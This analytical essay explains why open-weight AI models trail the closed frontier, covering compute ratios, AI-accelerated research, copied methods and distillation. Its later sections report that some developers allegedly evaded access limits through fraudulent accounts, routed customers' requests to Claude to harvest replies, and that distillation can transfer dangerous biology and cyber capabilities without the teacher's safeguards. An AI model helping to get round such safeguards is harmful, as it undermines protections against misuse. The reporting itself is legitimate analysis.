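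The close readers were relying partly on impressions, and Mowshowitz admitted to more uncertainty than usual because few people had been able to try Kimi K3 for long. He also could not readily explain some of its strong results. It came first on a legal benchmark and second only to Fable 5 in a debating competition between models, where memorised answers would be of little use. Open models do not always disappoint specialists in real work, either. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, though mainly because it was fast and simple.

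A joint test by the British and American institutes supports the less favourable view, at least for long tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave Kimi K3 a 32-step exercise that AISI had used before. On average it reached step 17, a clear advance on the open model GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier and reached step 11. The best American models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the exercise in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. The institutes called the test preliminary and did not convert the result into a lag in months.

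Some of that progress came from size. With 2.8 trillion weights, Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, and Mowshowitz thought another Moonshot model of that size would probably have performed about as well. Making a model larger reliably improves it but takes more computing power each time, and he expected it to be a while before Moonshot could do it again.

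## What a large difference in computing power does to the gap

Moonshot cannot put all its compute into another model as large as Kimi K3 because, like every AI developer, it also needs compute to serve users and to run experiments on how to train the next model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 64 percent to make its models more capable, including both experiments and final training runs. In practice, experiments take most of the money that AI companies spend on compute, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho.

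In a typical experiment, a developer trains a smaller model with one change, such as a different mix of data, to see whether it does better. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says that such tests are essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run. The example of Grok 4 suggests why. Elon Musk's company xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked methods the other laboratories had found.

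Experiments are also where a follower finds it hardest to save compute. It can concentrate its chips on one final run for a few months, but the search for better methods goes on all year. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it can try a tenth as many ideas, or use smaller models. Small tests can mislead, because many methods help more as training runs get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer with only enough compute for the small run might discard it. Stockfish's contributors did not have this problem, because they could test each change in the finished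 engine.

### How large the difference is

According to Ho's comparison for Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. If MiniMax and Zhipu spent about the same amount, each spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did. The comparison does not include Moonshot, whose Kimi models now lead the open-weight field.

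The difference between countries is similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. These figures suggest that one American company had about as much compute as all of China, though they don't measure quite the same thing.

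Individual sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) describes one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

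All these ratios describe companies, countries or buildings, and the ratio between two training runs can be much smaller. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for its final run, while the follower has 10 units and uses 3. The leader has ten times the compute overall but uses only 3.3 times as much in the final run. The follower then has only 7 units left for experiments and serving customers, while the leader has 90.

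### From a compute ratio to a lag

A simple model converts a difference in compute into a lag in months. It assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A method that is twice as efficient therefore counts the same as twice the compute.

Let the leader's effective compute grow *G*-fold a year, and let the leader always have *R* times as much as the follower. If the follower is *L* years behind, it has what the leader had *L* years ago. The leader's effective compute has grown *G*<sup>*L*</sup>-fold since then, so

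*G*<sup>*L*</sup> = *R*

and therefore

*L* = ln *R* / ln *G*

If *R* = 10, compute grows 4-fold a year and methods improve 6-fold a year, then *G* = 24. The lag is then 2.303 / 3.178 = 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months.

This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, but its result is well above the average lag of four months that Epoch AI measured for early 2026. A four-month lag would mean an effective ratio of only 24<sup>4/12</sup>, or about 2.9, so something else must account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. Under Epoch's stricter rule, which gives a lag of six months, the effective ratio is 4.9 and the remaining factor is about 2.

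| Comparison | Ratio | Lag if this were the effective ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending and that of MiniMax and Zhipu together, 2025 | over 10 | over 8.7 months |
| AI computing capacity in the United States and China | about 7 | 7.5 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 14 | 10 months |

Followers may make up for part of their shortfall in compute by using a larger share of what they have for the final training run. They also copy methods and train on the answers of stronger models. Ho thinks these two practices can make a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but probably can't close it.

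The lag stays the same if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's does, however much compute both have. This fits Ho's rough impression that the overall difference in compute has not changed much and that open models have stayed a fairly constant distance behind. If the leader's compute grows 4-fold a year and the follower's 3-fold, while their methods improve equally fast, the ratio rises from 10 to 13.3 after one year and 17.8 after two, and the lag rises from 8.7 months to 9.8 and then 10.9. If the follower's compute instead grew 5-fold a year, the lag would shrink but take more than ten years to disappear.

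AlphaZero had stopped improving, so a follower whose effective compute started at a tenth of AlphaZero's and grew 24-fold a year would have caught up after 8.7 months and then pulled ahead.

Ho expects the gap between American and Chinese developers to narrow little over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a shortage of domestic chips hold Chinese companies back. He is less sure about the longer term, since Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and China's own chip production may catch up.

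### How solid are the growth rates?

The figure of 4-fold growth in compute falls between two other published rates. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes the doubling time in its title from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, and this equals 5.3-fold growth a year. Bogaart and colleagues report slower growth in the supply of chips, with the computing capacity added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

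How fast methods improve is harder to measure. The 6-fold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three other estimates, all near 3-fold a year, and argues that their agreement means little. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third the cost of running one.

An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, produced a still lower figure, a 1.9-fold gain in training efficiency per year. They combined the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data of each year, and trained small models on the combinations. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 44 times together. But their runs used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations,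 and they tested only pre-training and published recipes, so they would have missed gains from reinforcement learning, secret methods and anything that helps only in large runs.

| Growth in compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Lag with a tenfold ratio | Ratio that gives a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.7 months | 2.0 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 11.1 months | 2.3 |
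| 4-fold | 6-fold | 8.7 months | 2.9 |
| 5.3-fold | 6-fold | 8.0 months | 3.2 |

Even the fastest growth in the table gives a lag twice as long as the one Epoch measured, and slower growth gives an even longer one. Open-weight models are therefore closer to the frontier than they would be if they had a tenth of the effective compute.

### Better methods and smaller training runs

An account by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the size of the final run look less important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better methods had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier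 without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

Kaplan also published figures for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), compares these figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
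|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company are comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at predicting text, but it scored 10.5 points higher. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite its weaker pre-training. The gains must have come largely from later training. That training also uses compute, so the table does not prove that better methods accounted for all of the gains.

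A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is probably within reach of the larger open-weight developers. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so 25,000 of them would finish in about four months. Epoch AI estimates that the world has the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. If a tenth of that is in China, the run would use just over 1 percent of China's share.

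Readers pointed out limits of the disclosure the next day in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The figure includes post-training but covers only "most" models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He guessed that methods discovered in 2026 tripled effective compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer with the new methods could make an equally good model with 10<sup>26</sup>, while one without them would still need the full amount.

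So smaller runs help followers only once they have the methods. The leaders have reason to keep their methods secret, and Anthropic seems to have some that others lack. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic also let METR study its internal data that autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

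Finding new methods takes experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account therefore implies that a small compute budget hinders a follower less in the final training run than in finding the methods to use in it.

Ho acknowledges that scarcity can make researchers inventive. DeepSeek found several ways to save compute, and KataGo matched Facebook's Go program with a fiftieth of the computing power. But the advances that mattered most for today's models, including the transformer (the network design they use) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Leading companies also pay more. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. When an open-weight developer publishes a new method, the leaders can use it too, so the ratio between them doesn't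 change.

A formula from Ryan Greenblatt gives a sense of how much experiments matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to describe progress in methods:

rate of progress ∝ (research labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

With the same labor and a tenth of the compute, a follower's methods would improve at about 35 percent (10<sup>−0.45</sup>) of the leader's rate. If the leader's methods improve 6-fold a year, the follower's would improve only 1.9-fold, and the lag in the model above would grow by more than four months every year. This overstates the problem, because the follower is looking for ideas the leader has already found, which are probably easier to find. But measured lags have not grown nearly that fast since 2023, so followers must be getting many of their methods from outside.

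### AI that speeds up AI research

Greenblatt's formula treats labor and compute as separate inputs, but AI now does part of the labor. In April 2026, Ho called this a wildcard because the leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research. At the time, he thought the gains were noticeable at most. By November, there was much stronger evidence of such gains.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adopted, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The goal in this test is fixed, though, and Anthropic found that Claude was still much weaker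 at deciding which problems were worth working on.

Choosing good experiments saves compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent always ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

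If the trend holds, a developer using the best model gets 2<sup>4/3</sup>, or about 2.5, times as much out of the same experiments as one using a model four months behind. If both had the same number of chips, the leader would in effect have 2.5 times as many for research. The follower could avoid part of this handicap by paying for the leader's model, but only after its release. 机器之心 reports that in November Anthropic was using an internal model that scored 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model, while Fable 5.1 had scored 4.7 points above Fable 5.

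*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's study of the combined effect on one company, Anthropic. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of it to AI.

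Doubling the overall pace of progress would require AI to speed up the researchers themselves much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Methods are only one part of effective compute, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Labor is only one input into finding methods. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must increase by the square of that speedup, or 4- to 9-fold. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's estimate, which is very uncertain, is about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12-fold.

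In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup below 4 percent. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers slow down substantially.

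Tadepalli disagrees about the cause of the acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company also had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. When he counts that extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This would not help followers, since most of them cannot expand their research compute at the same rate.

Suppose a leader moves at 1.7 times the old pace and a follower stays at the old one. In a year, the follower makes as much progress as the leader makes in seven months, so it falls another five months behind, even if the ratio of their computing budgets stays the same. The leader's better models can also help it find the next improvement sooner, which could widen the gap further. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

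That is close to a worst case for followers, because they use AI in their research too. If everyone sped up equally, the lag in months would shrink. At double the pace, the 8.7 months in the example would become 4.3, but the difference in effective compute would still be tenfold.

Leading developers may also choose to slow down. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Secrets can leak, too. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained an AI able to replace its researchers soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights.

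Public benchmarks may be slow to show a lead that closed laboratories gain with unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of Anthropic's internal models, which published estimates of how far open-weight models lag do not include.

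## Copying methods and learning from a stronger model's answers

Open-weight developers partly make up for having less compute by drawing on the leaders' work. They can work out a leader's method and use it in their own training, or they can train their models on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation.

### Rebuilding a method

The volunteers who built Leela Chess Zero could read AlphaZero's published method, and one of AlphaZero's developers answered their questions. Later imitators had much less information to work from.

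In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. For months DeepMind described the program only in outline. A small academic team knew that a single network predicted a three-dimensional structure from a set of related protein sequences, and roughly what kinds of parts the network had, but not its exact design or how DeepMind had trained it. The team published its own program, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper and about seven months after the contest. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold's predictions for the contest proteins scored 80.3 out of 100 for similarity to the real structures, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much compute.

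OpenAI disclosed even less about o1, and DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Its essay also reports a rumor that Anthropic rebuilt the basic method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true delays longer.

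| Original | What outsiders knew | Copy | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | method and most settings | Leela Chess Zero | 17 months to the main TCEC title | level with a newer Stockfish |
| AlphaFold 2 | outline of the design | RoseTTAFold | 7 months | 80.3 against 90.2 |
| o1-preview | very little | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months | equal on several benchmarks |

The system copied fastest was the one outsiders knew least about. DeepSeek was probably faster than Leela largely because it had its own chips and paid staff, while Leela relied on volunteers. American agencies also allege that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of American models, which may have helped.

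Knowing that a method works helps a follower even when the details are secret. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for making a model reason, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. A follower that knows which idea worked needs one month. One that knows only that some idea on the list worked still needs 5.5 months on average, but it won't give up after six failures, and it can risk moving people and chips from other projects. If it can rule out half the ideas by studying the released model, the average falls to three months.

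Methods also spread when researchers gossip or change jobs. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have a further advantage because they deliberately share ideas and build on each other's models, whereas American researchers mostly swap secrets informally with friends.

Even a follower that learned the whole method on the day of a release would still need time to train a new model. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three months to move further ahead. The follower also has to find out which settings work for its own model. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu were still using much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. The essay also cites an economic study of companies working on similar technology, which found that a company's market value rose by 2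 to 3 percent when the others raised their research spending by 10 percent. Market value is a poor measure of a model's capability, but a benefit of that size would not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

The leading closed laboratories can copy methods too. Any of them can use two methods that DeepSeek published, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs and a simpler form of reinforcement learning. Open-weight developers publish far more of their methods than closed ones do, so the published literature may help the closed laboratories more. Open-weight developers gain mainly from closed laboratories' methods that leak or can be guessed.

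### How distillation works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions or tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It throws out answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved answers piece by piece, much as in pre-training.

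The term once had a narrower meaning, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. In the original technique, from 2015, the student learned the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Training reduced the quantity

−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *q*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the student's. AlphaZero's loss has a term of the same form, with the program's own search as the teacher.

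Outsiders who use a closed model generally see only the text it produces. They can train the student to reduce −log *q*<sub>k</sub> for each token *k* in the teacher's answer, where *q*<sub>k</sub> is the probability the student gives that token. Averaged over enough answers, this is equivalent to the original technique, but each answer carries less information. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60 percent, "but" 30 percent and "and" 10 percent. The original technique gives the student all three numbers at once, while someone with only the text sees a single word and would need many answers to recover the proportions.

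The student picks up the teacher's way of working through problems, its style and some of its knowledge. The transfer can extend beyond the questions the developer asked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, distillation helped a model gain dangerous capabilities in biology and cyber security without the teacher's safeguards, even when the saved exchanges contained little on those subjects.

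The developer doesn't get the teacher's weights, training data or training environments. Epoch AI therefore thinks distillation cannot fully explain how a model learns to reason across many kinds of task, which usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. But a stronger model can help with that training too, by grading the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

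### What smaller models learned from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek tested distillation by training small open models on answers from R1. It used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI collected for R1 and four distilled models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
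|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent of its score on AIME, which has harder problems. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The larger students did much better. The table makes the 32-billion-weight student look closer to R1's size than it is. R1 has 671 billion weights in total but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

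Without a teacher, the students would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to reach the same scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same scores on MATH. Because the estimate depends so much on the benchmark, Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than their teacher models, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56 percent of comparisons. However, the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge.

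The essay tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold. One of its examples measures tokens and another measures weights, and neither converts neatly into compute. Still, the estimate is about the right size to explain the measured lag, which implied that followers make up for a factor of 2 to 3.5. Copied methods and larger final runs probably account for some of that factor too.

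### A chess network that learned from Stockfish

Chess allows a cleaner test, because the teacher can supply unlimited answers and games measure the student's strength accurately. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn to play like Stockfish without looking ahead. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the estimates. To play, a network evaluated each legal move once and chose the one it rated highest.

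| Player | Looks ahead? | Rating in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | no | 2025 |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | no | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | no | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | yes | 2711 |
| AlphaZero's value network | no | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 search passes | yes | 2470 |
| Leela's value network | no | 2418 |
| Leela, 400 search passes | yes | 2858 |

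The largest transformer played at grandmaster level against people in fast online games and solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles. Few of these positions had appeared in its training data, so it had learned something general. But it was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, which gives it an expected score of about 9 percent in a match between them. Doubling the size of the network from 136 to 270 million weights had added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether more scale would close the gap or new ideas would be needed.

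The network was weaker partly because of its setup. It saw only the current position, so it could not tell when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. When several moves all seemed to win, it sometimes switched between plans and failed to win. The researchers patched both problems, the second with some help from Stockfish. The larger difficulty is that Stockfish had calculated each estimate by searching ahead, while the network had to produce a similar number in a single step.

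A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, so it is not limited in quite the same way. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that a student model will equal its teacher if it has enough of the teacher's answers. This student had billions of answers, all from a program that anyone can run, and was still far behind that program.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

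OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow competitors to train on their models' answers, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Both say Chinese developers got around their access limits. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, as Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* reported. Later that month, Anthropic accused three companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

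The numbers then grew quickly. In June Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories and given figures for five. The last column below shows each total divided by the length of the period.

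| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

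If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, they totaled about 1.5 trillion, several hundred times what DeepSeek used to train the small Qwen models. But not every exchange became training data. Anthropic's report says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the replies for training.

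The US government has sided with the companies. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models. The same day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

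On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA published an advisory naming six Chinese companies. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) summarizes it. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They alleged that DeepSeek had used it to train R1 and that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

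The accused companies have mostly not answered in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and Alibaba did not reply to a request for comment in June. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying they lacked evidence or legal basis. It called them a double standard because, it said, many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on distillation.

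That last argument is only partly right. Anthropic says that when it released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Data collection can therefore begin almost as soon as a model is released. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 only about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. That is enough time for some post-training, which the advisory says Moonshot used the data for, but not for pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Even if the accusation is true, Fable 5 can explain only part of Kimi K3's ability.

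Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because it consists of account records held by the accusers, who compete with the accused. The advisory isn't fully independent either, as Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation. Researchers have found a little outside evidence by comparing how often models use particular words and phrases, which can suggest which models learned from which. Epoch AI notes that one such analysis seems to show DeepSeek switching from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, but is unsure how much weight to give it. Some Chinese developers very likely trained on American models' answers, given the number and detail of the reports, but the exact totals are less certain.

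### How much depends on distillation

Nobody has measured how much of the open models' capability comes from distillation, and informed opinions differ widely. The agencies consider it the core of Chinese development. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that its effect "has been oversold". He thinks a stronger model's answers are an excellent way to start teaching a student model to reason, but that they are not the main source of Chinese progress and losing them would not slow the companies much. Lambert, taking a position between them, thinks constant distillation explains a large part of the open models' ability to keep up, but expects it to matter less as models learn more from their own trial and error.

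ByteDance is a possible comparison because its founder reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was weak for the compute used to train it, as would be expected if the ban slowed progress. But this is a guess about one model, and a training run can produce a weak model for many other reasons.

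Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test of how much open-weight developers depend on Claude. In October Anthropic said that, in early results, the safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If open-weight developers depend heavily on Claude, their models should start to fall further behind. There was no sign of this by early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days behind the closed frontier. But Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected earlier or on answers from other companies' models, so any effect may not appear until 2027.

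Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to stronger models' answers would set Chinese labs back only temporarily, because Chinese data companies would fill the gap, and that independent labs would be hurt most. These include Moonshot and Z.ai, which make some of the best open-weight models, so open-weight development could suffer more than Chinese AI as a whole.

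Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that open models are now good enough to act as teachers. A developer can train on their answers without using Claude or GPT. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its own model, Inkling. Once an open model has a capability, developers can copy it into other models this way, but someone still has to bring in each new capability from the frontier.

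Not all American companies want tighter rules. In July Nvidia published a letter, signed by Meta and Microsoft among others, which defended distillation as an essential technique and asked policymakers to deal with unlawful extraction separately. Nobody seems to have tested the legality of distillation in court. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that the accusers had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

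### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A common argument is that distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher but never past it, because the student can only learn what the teacher already does. This is roughly true of pure imitation, since a student that copies every answer also copies the mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to produce a player much better than Stockfish.

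Stockfish got past Leela because its fast search and constant testing added strength that Leela's evaluations did not contain. In the transformer experiment, 400 passes of search raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points over its value network alone, and Leela's by 440. If search added 440 points to the largest transformer, its rating would be about 2740, slightly above the Stockfish it learned from. An imperfect copy might therefore beat the original with search, though nobody in the experiment tried this, and the transformer would be too slow for serious competition.

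An open-weight laboratory has several ways to add something of its own. One is to check the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40 percent of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight is right is

1 − 0.6<sup>8</sup> = 0.98

A developer that can recognize correct answers could train a student model to give only the teacher's correct answers on the first attempt, which might make the student more reliable than the teacher. The developer could also combine the best answers from several teachers, or continue with reinforcement learning after the student has learned what it can from them.

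Z.ai may have done something like this with GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Z.ai built its own cyber security exercises, had the top model of an American company other than Anthropic solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. It had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because of the safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, yet GLM-5.3 came close to its cyber capabilities. Ordinary distillation would be enough to explain this if the unnamed model that solved the exercises was about as strong as Mythos Preview. If it was clearly weaker, Z.ai's own training must have made up the difference.

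These additions would put an open model ahead only if closed laboratories could not use them too. Stockfish had this kind of advantage, because Leela could not adopt the same fast search without giving up the large network that made its evaluations accurate. But closed laboratories already use answer checking and reinforcement learning, with more compute and a stronger starting model.
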